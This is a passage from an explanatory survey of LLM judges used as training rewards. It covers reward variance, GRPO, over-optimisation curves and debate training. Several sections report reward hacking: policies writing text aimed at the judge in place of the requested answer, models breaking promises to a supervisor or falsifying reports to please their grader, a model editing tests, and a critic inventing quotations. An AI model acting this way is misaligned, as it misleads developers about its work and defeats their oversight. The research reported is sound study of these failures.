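where the variance is the average over the training prompts at the start. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof has to rule out the possibility that training starts slowly and then speeds up. It does so by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient.

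The bound holds for exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. It also gives a minimum rather than a prediction. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong, but it shows this only for the simple policies in the example. The inaccurate model in that proof succeeds because it scores one good answer far above everything else.

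Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a judge gives high scores only to answers with a worked example. A policy that never writes worked examples always gets the same low score, while one that sometimes does gets both high and low scores, which give it a clear signal. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models did badly with the Tulu policy, but that is a conjecture.

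### A perfect reward that teaches slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold-standard judge. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the comparisons involved the policy's own outputs. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change how the outputs for each prompt are ranked.

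| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold standard | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold standard, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, even when scored by the gold-standard judge. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imitations also worked better than training directly on the gold standard. With longer training, the gains from the imitations levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

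After one epoch, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and 0.94 with an average of the two. Only six reward models were compared, so the confidence interval for 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The flattened reward is also artificial, since shrinking the scores 1,000-fold on half of the prompts is nearly the same as deleting those prompts. The experiment confirms that low variance slows training, but it doesn't show that accurate judges often produce low-variance rewards.

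A second experiment used several starting policies and four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold-standard score to rise accordingly. The best reward model differed between policies and wasn't always the most accurate one. In R-Align, too, accuracy predicted policy performance less well than another property of the judge, the soundness of its reasons.

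### What changes under GRPO

Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, a method that compares each reward with the other rewards for the same prompt but doesn't rescale the difference. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, which removes most of judge E's handicap:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage, judge E | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
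| GRPO advantage, judge F | −0.63 | −1.26 | +1.26 | +0.63 |

Judge E's tiny differences now change the model as much as judge F's large ones, and in better directions. The same division would almost completely undo the 1,000-fold shrinking in the Pythia experiment. A nearly flat reward is therefore probably less of a problem under GRPO than the theory suggests, provided the small differences are real. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat their comparison of public reward models, but not their test of the flattened reward.

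Small differences between a judge's scores are often unreliable. If judge E's score for the same answer varies from one reading to the next with a standard deviation of 0.05, it puts neighbouring answers in the right order only 56% of the time, yet GRPO still turns its scores into full-sized advantages. Razin and colleagues make the same objection to multiplying all rewards by a constant, which amplifies the noise along with the signal.

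Exact ties are worse, because no rescaling can separate equal scores. If judge E had to give a whole number from 0 to 10, all four answers would get a 5 and every advantage would be zero. Partial ties also lose information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight answers with rewards of 0.6, 0 and six times 0.8, where 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The six tied answers each get an advantage of +0.47, and the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but not which of the six is best.

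### Ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts

Zhang and colleagues measured how much ties matter in practice. Their judges graded answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of weighted criteria written for each question. One version of the judge marked each criterion true or false, and the other rated from 0 to 10 how well the answer met it. With five equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six different rewards, while ratings allow 51.

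They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of eight answers. They used each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, to train each policy, and evaluated each trained policy on two tests in its subject. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and in seven of them also reduced the share of groups in which all eight answers got the same score. Ratings led to the higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons.

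The split between the two judges is more interesting than the total:

| Judge | Effect of ratings on the judge's accuracy | Comparisons that ratings won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

Ratings usually made the small judge more accurate, but most of its test results got slightly worse. They made the larger judge less accurate, but the policies trained with it mostly improved. Choosing the format by accuracy would have been a mistake with both judges.

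The result is suggestive at best. If the two formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would win at least 10 of 16 about 23% of the time. Many of the gaps are also smaller than the variation between repeated runs. With the larger judge, the average gain was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was measured against the majority vote of three stronger models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2), not against human labels. GPT-OSS-120B also graded the finished policies. Larger policies might respond differently.

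Ties don't explain all the differences between judging methods either. Asking the judge for its verdict before its written critique produced the best policies in 12 of 16 comparisons, although it didn't consistently reduce ties. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the critique comes first, a mistake in it can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. Grading all the criteria in one call was cheaper but did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. That method increased ties and lowered accuracy, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the results worse.

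### Choosing a judge for its spread as well as its agreement

*CogEvol* (2026), a technical report from the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University, describes how these problems appear in a commercial system. CogEvol's models turn a course outline into slides or interactive web pages, such as a circuit simulator or a spelling game. The models are trained with GRPO, in groups of eight outputs. The reward combines automatic checks with judges' scores of the rendered page.

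With the first version of the judges' prompts, scores clustered near the maximum. On 500 pages from a 27-billion-parameter model, the judge gave 91% of pages 5 out of 5 for scientific correctness. After the team rewrote the prompts to describe what each score means, that share fell to 3% and the average fell from 4.88 to 3.54, which left room for better pages to score higher.

To check whether the lower scores still separated good pages from bad ones, the team also compared the judges with human ratings of 128 pages. Spearman's correlation rose from 0.67 with the old prompts to 0.74 with the new ones, and adding the automatic checks raised it to 0.75.

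On a scale from 0 to 1, the full reward averaged 0.54 for these pages and the human ratings averaged 0.25. This gap would matter if the score were used to decide which pages to publish, but a constant excess has no effect under GRPO. Scoring pages too high harms training only when different pages end up with the same maximum score.

The correlation of 0.74 is weaker evidence about training than it seems, because the pages came from eight prompts and two models of very different strength. A judge could achieve much of this correlation by telling the strong model's pages from the weak one's, but GRPO compares pages that one model makes for one prompt. As with GPT-5's scores for Chatbot Arena answers, the correlation could fall sharply once differences between prompts are removed. *CogEvol* also doesn't compare models trained with the old and new prompts, so it is plausible but untested that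 the rewrite improves training.

Ties caused trouble in the slide training too. The team added a random adjustment of up to 0.03 to the advantages so that groups with identical scores wouldn't produce a zero gradient. The adjustment carries no information about which slide is better, and its effects should cancel out on average. A larger problem appeared when the team took all its prompts from a single source. The eight slides in each group became so alike that their scores converged, and within 200 steps the model was worse than before reinforcement learning. A lack of signal alone would have left the model unchanged, so it may have been learning from noise in the small score differences that remained. Going back to prompts from several sources fixed the problem.

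The team deliberately made the reward disagree with people in one respect. A program opens each page in a browser and operates its controls, and a page that doesn't respond gets a reward of zero, however good it looks. This happened to 18 of the 128 rated pages. Human raters gave 13 of them some credit for their design, although the 18 averaged only 0.32 out of 5.

The team introduced the rule because a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier reward, based largely on screenshots, had learned to make attractive games that didn't work. Its score on games fell by 12.1 points. When the team retrained from the same checkpoint on the same data, with the browser test and the zero rule in the reward, the score rose by 5.8 points. Both changes were measured with the new reward, which favours the model trained on it. Human testers found fewer unusable pages from the 27-billion-parameter version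 (3 of 30) than from an earlier build (6 of 24), but the samples were small and the prompts differed.

Adding the automatic checks lowered the reward's Pearson correlation with the human ratings from 0.72 to 0.68, mostly because of the zero rule. A developer who chose the reward by its correlation would have left out the checks that made the games playable.

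## Reward hacking: how trained models exploit a judge

The *CogEvol* model learned to make attractive but broken games because its screenshot-based reward overrated them. The same can happen with any judge that makes mistakes. Developers measure a judge's agreement with people on outputs that existed before training, and training then pushes the model toward whatever the judge scores highest. Some of the resulting outputs are better, but others are ones that people wouldn't rate as highly as the judge does, and these may have been too rare in the labelled set to affect the agreement rate.

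### How a rare error becomes the usual output

Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's answers contains a trick that makes the judge score it 9 out of 9, although people would call the answer useless. The judge scores all other answers exactly as people do, and none gets more than 8. On a labelled set of 1,000 answers, the judge's expected rate of agreement with people is 99.9%.

Best-of-16 would pick a trick answer on 1.6% of prompts, because most sets of 16 don't contain one, while best-of-1,000 would pick one on 63%. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because every update changes what the policy writes next. Under GRPO with groups of eight, a trick answer appears in only 0.8% of groups at first, but its advantage can be as high as +2.65, the maximum for one answer in a group of eight. Training then makes trick answers more likely, so they appear in more groups, until nearly every answer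 contains the trick and the same unchanged judge scores nearly all of them wrongly.

A judge that favours lists or long answers has a common error instead of a rare one, so the policy finds it sooner.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how output quality changes as optimisation continues. Using human judges would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on its preferences for up to 90,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold-standard score.

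To measure how far a policy had moved, they took the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between its output probabilities and those of the starting policy. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in the gold-standard score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how much the reward model's errors reduce them. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. In best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

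Best-of-n moves slowly along its curve because its KL divergence is only

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.3, the best choice would be 43 answers, and the gain would disappear at about 180,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

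Random noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of score brings an expected gain in quality of

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, that is half a point. The policy improves less than its scores do, but it never gets worse. A falling curve is therefore evidence of systematic errors, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

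Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold-standard scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise sooner. A penalty on the KL divergence acted like early stopping and didn't change the gold-standard score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

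The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold-standard score. A plain quadratic in d fits about as well, so the shape is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of preference labels, which a developer would need when deciding how many labels to buy.

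Gao and colleagues also left out policies that actively manipulate the judge. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) repeated the gold-standard design with newer models and judges that reason before scoring. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores on about 164,000 examples.

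Some of these judges learned to output only a score. The others learned to reason before scoring, and their training had two stages. They first imitated the gold-standard judge's written reasoning (distillation), then trained by GRPO with a squared-error reward for matching its scores. The second stage mostly fixed formatting, reducing the share of badly formed judgments, such as those whose text never ended, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

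Liu and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using each judge in turn to supply the reward. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and had the gold-standard judge score the trained policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge before policy training, measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100 on 738 examples.

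| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Reward hacking, as above |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Reward hacking, as above |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | Kept rising to a high level |

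A judge's agreement did not predict how well the policies trained with it performed. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that collapsed, while the distilled 4B judge, with lower agreement than either 14B judge, produced policies that the gold-standard judge rated highly. Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them.

Every policy trained with a score-only judge ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed hacking and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Rubrics, which were lists of criteria that the gold-standard judge wrote for each prompt, raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but policies trained with the fine-tuned version still hacked it.

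Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with the 14B score-only judge and the Llama policy. They tested four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and reward hacking occurred with all of them. The mathematics of the penalty suggests why it is such a blunt tool. When training maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of an answer by

e^(extra reward / λ)

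If a trick answer starts as one in 1,000 outputs and scores 9, while all other answers score 5, trick answers would make up 5% of the final policy's output with λ = 1 and 75% with λ = 0.5. A penalty strong enough to keep them rare would equally hold back a rare but excellent answer with the same score.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues distilled two more 8B judges from shorter reasoning. One wrote 43 tokens on average and had an agreement of 79.88, and the other wrote 200 tokens and had an agreement of 85.99. The main version wrote 982 tokens. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed worse reward hacking than those trained with the 200-token judge, and neither judge matched the main one on average. Policies trained with the smallest distilled judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, still declined, though less than those trained with a score-only judge of the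 same size.

### Outputs that the gold-standard judge also overrated

The high scores in the last two rows of the table also came from reward hacking. Instead of doing what the user asked, the Llama policy wrote text that led the judge to score it as a proper response. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which is consistent with training reinforcing a rare trick once the policy had produced it.

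After seeing similar behaviour in early tests, Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judges to treat outputs written to win a high score as very poor. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target the new strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a public benchmark. Arena-Hard's second version uses a different judge (GPT-4.1), different prompts and pairwise comparisons instead of scores. The Llama policy trained with the distilled 4B judge reached 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on the hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3 (92.4% and 86.8%). These figures include the benchmark's correction for style, without which the second policy scored 99.2%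 and 97.2%.

The judges may have differed because distillation passed on the gold-standard judge's mistakes along with its standards. A policy that learned to exploit the distilled judge would then exploit the original as well. Reasoning judges trained without distillation made different mistakes, so the tricks that worked on them failed on the gold-standard judge. This doesn't explain why policies trained with the distilled judge also succeeded with GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and must share some of the same weaknesses. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, though, and Liu and colleagues can only guess that the starting model made the difference.

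No people rated these outputs, so the study didn't measure how far human ratings would have fallen. A user who asked for an essay and didn't get one would presumably give a very low rating. The result is also a problem for the gold-standard design, because the policies that manipulated the judge got the highest gold-standard scores, and only reading the outputs revealed the failure. A falling gold-standard score is good evidence of over-optimisation, but one that keeps rising may mean only that the gold-standard judge has the same weakness as the judge used in training.

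### Models that side with their grader

Both of these Llama policies could have learned to behave this way through trial and error, without any notion of a judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning also makes models act on their beliefs about what their grader will reward, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

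The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents describing the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool. It could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

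| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, grader wants completion | Broke the promise, grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than the rates because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, which probably made the models more honest in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

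Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They tested four checkpoints on 14 coding evaluations, each time giving two parties conflicting preferences. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader over training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. When neither party was the grader, the balance changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the shift towards the grader happened simply because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better.

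Training that rewards cheating had a stronger effect. After the open model gpt-oss-120b learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests, the grader's preference shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on short Python tasks, compared with 33 for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main evaluations. The grader in the documents was also an automatic one for code, not an LLM judge trained on human labels. Still, checking a judge's agreement with people wouldn't rule out the same tendency, because a reward-seeking model's outputs look normal wherever the judge and people agree.

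### Measuring agreement again after training

The most direct check on a judge is to have people label some of the trained policy's outputs. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this after using GRPO to improve models' recall of facts. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each short answer matched a reference answer. People checked 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after it:

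| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the judge accepted | 45 | 59 |
| Right answers that the judge rejected | 11 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejected | 44 | 36 |
| Agreement with people | 89% | 95% |

A policy that had learned to exploit the judge would have produced wrong answers that the judge accepted, but the judge accepted none of the 36 wrong answers after training. The 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate is 0% to about 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take several hundred wrong answers with no false acceptances. The rise from 89% to 95% is less important. It could easily be chance in samples this small, but nothing suggests a fall.

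The policy also had little room to persuade the judge, because it could write only a brief answer and the judge had the correct one to compare it with. Liu and colleagues' policies wrote up to 2,048 tokens, and their judges had no reference answer.

For open-ended writing, the same check takes more work. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tracked how well a judge's scores matched an expert's while a policy trained on the judge's scores, and they needed on the order of 1,000 expert scores for a clean measurement. They measured the correlation within each prompt, because a training step improves the policy only to the extent that the two sets of scores rise and fall together across its answers to the same prompt. In their experiments, this correlation fell during training, and it fell faster with judges that were easier to exploit.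 It isn't a reliable warning, however, because the expert score sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive.

### Fresh feedback during training

Stopping at the peak would avoid most of the damage, but the judge's scores keep rising, so they don't show where the peak is. Ye and Benton used a small number of expert reviews to find it. In their basic method, the policy trains on the judge's scores for 50 steps, and then the expert reviews about 100 new outputs. If the expert's scores have clearly fallen, they stop training and use the expert's written comments to revise the judge's instructions. They stop promptly because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

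They tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. In each case the judge was built on the same model as the policy, and a stronger Claude Opus model served as the expert. They compared the gains with those from training directly on the expert's scores, which took about 150,000 reviews for the stories.

| How the judge changed | Stories: share of the full gain | Research plans: share of the full gain |
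|---|---|---|
| No updates, stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten grading rubric | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more reviews | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the rubric helped with the stories, though mostly the first time, and didn't help with the research plans. Fine-tuning the judge worked much better, and nobody had to spot the peak because the judge was updated every few hundred steps. The expert's written comments were essential. When Ye and Benton trained the judge on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the last row, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps after every update.

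Gao and colleagues had worked out what repeated updates should achieve in theory. If reinforcement learning covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The added term, βd log k, is the benefit of fresh feedback, and it raises the curve's peak to k times its original height. This assumes that each new reward model is as good on the current outputs as the first one was on the original outputs. Ye and Benton's rubric judges didn't meet this assumption, since their agreement with the expert usually didn't return to its starting level after an update. Their fine-tuned judges came closer.

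Even with twenty times fewer reviews, the stories still required about 7,500, which would take a person almost 1,900 hours at 15 minutes each. The expert was a language model, so the preferences recovered were that model's, with the same risk of shared weaknesses as in the study by Liu and colleagues. Ye and Benton tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

### Debate training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a method that helps the judge without changing it. The policy plays two roles. As the solver, it answers a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argues that the answer is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If six votes favor the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, so one role's reward rises only when the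 other's falls. After training, developers keep only the solver's answers.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems had known answers, which the team used to measure the results but not to reward the policy. They tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which has the same numerator as Cohen's kappa and Youden's J:

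MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Like kappa and J, the MCC falls towards zero when a judge accepts nearly every solution, whether or not it is right.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC and the policy's accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text aimed at the judge rather than the problem. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of declining.

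| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the known answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is more useful than one that peaks slightly higher and then declines.

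Letting the solver reply to the critic helped more when the judge was weaker. When the team turned off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, reward hacking happened faster. Allowing the reply then raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached with a single critique. Two simpler ideas failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, and making the solver number its steps lowered peak accuracy.

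The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post of the same title that accuracy would then collapse. The main results depend on limits of 50 to 150 words, which may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with these limits, the critic used capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations from the solution.

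A further experiment suggests that the judge was the main obstacle to better critiques. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when the team trained it with the known answers, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

Other evidence on debate is less favourable. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the policy's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy for the starting model, leaving the critic little to learn. Debate training also takes more steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trains the solver. All of these results come from mathematics, where a false objection conflicts with something the judge can check. Kenton and colleagues haven't tested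 the method on essays, advice or research plans, where persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder for a judge to recognise.

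## Whether agreement with humans shows that an answer is good

Most checks for reward hacking ultimately rely on human judgment. Raters label some of the trained policy's outputs, or an expert reviews them, and a drop in agreement with the judge shows that the judge has gone wrong. But if the policy has learned to write answers that people mistakenly approve of, the new labels will still agree with the judge, and the check will miss the problem. How serious this is depends on what the labels are supposed to measure.

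### When preference is the target

Someone who asks for a bedtime story, or for kinder wording in a condolence letter, wants text that people will like. One story is better than another only because of how readers respond to it, so a judge that predicts their responses measures quality directly. Helpfulness is partly like this too. Whether an explanation made sense to a beginner is for the beginner to judge, even if an expert finds it simplistic.

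The argument works best for considered preferences, which are what people would choose after reading both answers carefully and seeing how the advice turned out. A vote cast in ten seconds is evidence of a considered preference but can differ from it.

Human preference is also a practical signal because it covers more kinds of request than any other. A developer who distrusts human labels still has to score travel advice, for example, and usually does so with a rule or a model that reflects the developer's own taste.

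Preferences also contain information about mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score 900 outputs for overall quality and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Six of the ten kinds lowered the score, and the other four were rare. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered it much less, so the scores reflected accuracy only weakly.

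Correctness and safety don't depend on what raters think. The Federal Reserve's bond purchases normally lower mortgage rates, even if every rater prefers the opposite answer. The safety of medical advice depends on what happens to the person who follows it, which the rater never sees. Most answers have to be both correct and well put, and a single preference label combines the two.

### Errors that raters share

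Random disagreement tends to average out over many labels, but errors that raters share don't. Take again the raters who all choose wrongly on the same 15% of pairs. Let a be the judge's accuracy on the pairs that raters get right, and b its accuracy on the pairs that they get wrong:

accuracy = 0.85a + 0.15b

agreement = 0.85a + 0.15(1 − b)

| Judge | a | b | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
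| Copies the raters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Copies the raters, with some slips | 96% | 10% | 95.1% | 83.1% |
| Knows better, with some slips | 98% | 80% | 86.3% | 95.3% |

A developer who compared the last two judges by agreement would pick the one that makes more than three times as many mistakes.

The agreement reward also favors repeating the raters' errors over being right. Its average is the agreement rate, so the judge that is always right scores 0.85 and can reach 1.00 only by learning the raters' errors. If one of its eight judgments of a pair repeats the raters' mistake, GRPO reinforces that judgment and discourages the seven correct ones.

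The usual safeguards don't help. A larger test set only makes the 85% estimate more precise. Using only the pairs on which raters are unanimous removes none of the wrong labels. With the allowance of 0.1 that its designers chose for crowd workers, the alternative annotator test would reject the judge that is always right and accept the one that copies.

Raters rarely all make the same mistake, but when each is more likely than not to make it, a majority vote can be wrong more often than a single rater. If five raters each have an independent 70% chance of falling for a misleading answer, their majority vote is wrong 84% of the time.

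### The human simulator

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a more general version of the problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have information about what happened, so its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions using that information. They can train it only on questions that people can answer.

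Two kinds of reporter would do well on those questions. The direct translator puts the system's own knowledge into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person is mistaken, for example when the thief's picture is in place.

If every training label is correct, the human simulator and the translator both earn the full reward, so training favours neither. If people share an error on 15% of the training questions, the simulator earns 1.00 and the translator 0.85. Shared errors in the labels therefore make training favour the simulator.

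An LLM judge trained on human labels is in a similar position, although the vault is a thought experiment about reading knowledge out of another model. The judge might still learn the truth, because people's mistakes may be harder to learn, especially if the mistakes follow no pattern. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising reporters that were complex or slow, which might count against simulating a person, but for each such penalty they could describe a case where training still favoured the simulator. A judge would easily learn an error with a simple pattern, such as trusting confident writing.

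### Confident wording

Crowdworkers do seem to make that error. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told five models to answer in different styles, including a cautious one and an assertive one. Crowdworkers marked the errors without seeing these instructions. The three researchers also checked a sample themselves. Leaving out answers that refused the request, the shares with factual errors were:

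| Style | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order from the researchers. A judge trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to rate assertive answers as more likely to be true.

The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the styles may not really differ in how often they contain errors. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance. The crowdworkers' agreement with one another gave little sign of the problem. In the first experiment, their Gwet's AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. AC1 tends to be high when few items get a positive label, and raters who overlook the same errors will agree that there are none.

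Overall impressions seem to affect the error labels too. When crowdworkers saw an answer to a different question, they marked it down for factual errors as well as for relevance, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the question.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't show which causes which, since better answers may also sound more certain. Llama 2, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores, but the models differed in many other ways. The models are from 2023, so their error rates are out of date, but the raters' trust in confident wording is less likely to have changed.

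### Did training teach a model to mislead?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024). The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Both tasks have an answer key, so the researchers could measure how often the answers were correct. Paid raters judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

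| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

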